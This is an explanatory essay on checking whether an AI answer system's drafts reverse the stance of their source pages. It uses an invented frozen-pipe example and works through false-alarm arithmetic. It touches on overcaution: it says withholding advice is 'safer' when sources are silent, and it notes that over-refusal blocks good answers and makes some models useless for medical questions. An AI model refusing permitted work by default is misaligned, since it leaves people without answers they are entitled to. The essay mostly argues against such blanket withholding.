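Here is an invented example. A plumbing firm publishes a page called "What our plumbers wish you'd stop doing in a cold snap", which includes this paragraph:

"Some people use a blowtorch on a frozen pipe. It thaws the pipe in minutes. It also set fire to two lofts on our round last winter. A hairdryer on a low setting is slower but works well, once you've turned off the water and dried the floor."

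Someone asks how to thaw a frozen pipe quickly, and the system drafts: "Use a blowtorch, which thaws the pipe in minutes, or a hairdryer." The page mentions both methods, and the claim about speed is accurate, so a check that only looked for supporting text could easily pass the draft. The stance check finds two problems:

| Action in the draft | Author's stance | Text that shows it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
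| Use a blowtorch | Rejects | The title and the sentence about fires | Turn it into a warning |
| Use a hairdryer | Recommends, with conditions | The last sentence | Add the low setting, the water and the floor |

The revised answer is: "Turn off the water, dry the floor and warm the pipe with a hairdryer on a low setting. Don't use a blowtorch, which can start a fire." It is slightly longer than the draft and no longer offers the fastest method, which the user asked for.

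The example also shows why the fourth step is difficult. The title seems to condemn everything on the page, so a crude program would apply it to the hairdryer as well. To label both correctly, the classifier has to recognise that the last sentence offers an alternative.

### Four hard cases

**Quotation.** If a page says "'Just use a blowtorch,' my neighbour told me", the recommendation is the neighbour's, and the author might be mocking the neighbour or passing on a good tip. The check therefore has to label the speaker's stance and the author's separately, and only the author's should decide whether the draft can present the advice as the page's own. Treating every quotation as a mere mention would discard a lot of good advice, since a page that quotes a fire officer's advice, for example, usually endorses it.

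The check is weakest on irony. If the classifier took them literally, the joke about the open-plan loft and the glue comment would both pass. The site's name helps only if nobody has copied the joke to another site. A system could also search for an independent page that seriously recommends the action. That would probably have stopped the glue answer, since ordinary cooking advice doesn't include glue. If almost nobody has written seriously about a question, the search might find nothing for or against the action, and it is then safer to withhold the advice.

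TREC's assessors gave each page one label for one treatment, which works when the question specifies the treatment. A question like "How do I thaw a pipe?" doesn't specify a method, and a page may give mixed advice, describing five methods of which its author endorses two. Labelling each action separately solves this, but it requires more labels and creates more chances for mistakes. The penny challenge article was simpler because it described only one dare, which its author opposed.

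A yes-or-no label for endorsement hides any conditions the source attaches. A page that approves of feta in pregnancy only if the milk is pasteurised gets the same label as an answer that says "feta is safe". The check must record conditions separately and compare them one by one. Its first step must list claims as well as actions, because a check limited to instructions would miss statements that don't tell anyone to do anything, such as a normal range for a liver test.

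Each step can fail, and the failures add up. If each of the first four steps succeeds 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four succeed in

0.97⁴ = 89 percent

of cases. The figure of 97 percent is an assumption. There is some evidence that models can label stance consistently, since two of them agreed closely when they classified the answers in Amirshahi and colleagues' study, at 0.90 out of 1 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the others. But those were mostly replies to yes-or-no questions. Irony on a web page is much harder to label, and two models can agree and both be wrong.

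### False alarms and true catches

The check will also flag some answers that were fine. How many depends on how common reversed answers are, and we lack good figures for that. The closest is the 1.8 percent of direct opposites in Hu and colleagues' audit, but lost warnings may not explain all of those.

Assume that 1 percent of draft answers recommend something their source rejects. Assume too that the check catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts, 100 are reversed and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. In general, with a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *a*,

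share of flags that are right = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

The same check looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of drafts that are reversed | Caught, out of 10,000 drafts | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

At a base rate of 1 percent, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for there to be as many correct detections as false alarms.

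A system can improve these odds by checking only the riskier answers, such as those whose source page contains "do not", "avoid", "myth" or "mistakes". Suppose this selects 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts, including 80 of the 100 reversed ones. The check then catches 72 of the 80 and raises only 46 false alarms. The 20 reversed answers it never examines would probably include most of those drawn from jokes, which seldom contain these words.

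The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it withholds every flagged answer, it blocks more than five good answers for each bad one at the 1 percent base rate. The same over-refusal makes some models useless for medical questions. If the system shows the flagged passage with its heading and the sentences around it, most false alarms only make an answer longer. Withholding therefore makes sense mainly when the action could seriously hurt someone and the author's meaning is still unclear from the surrounding text.
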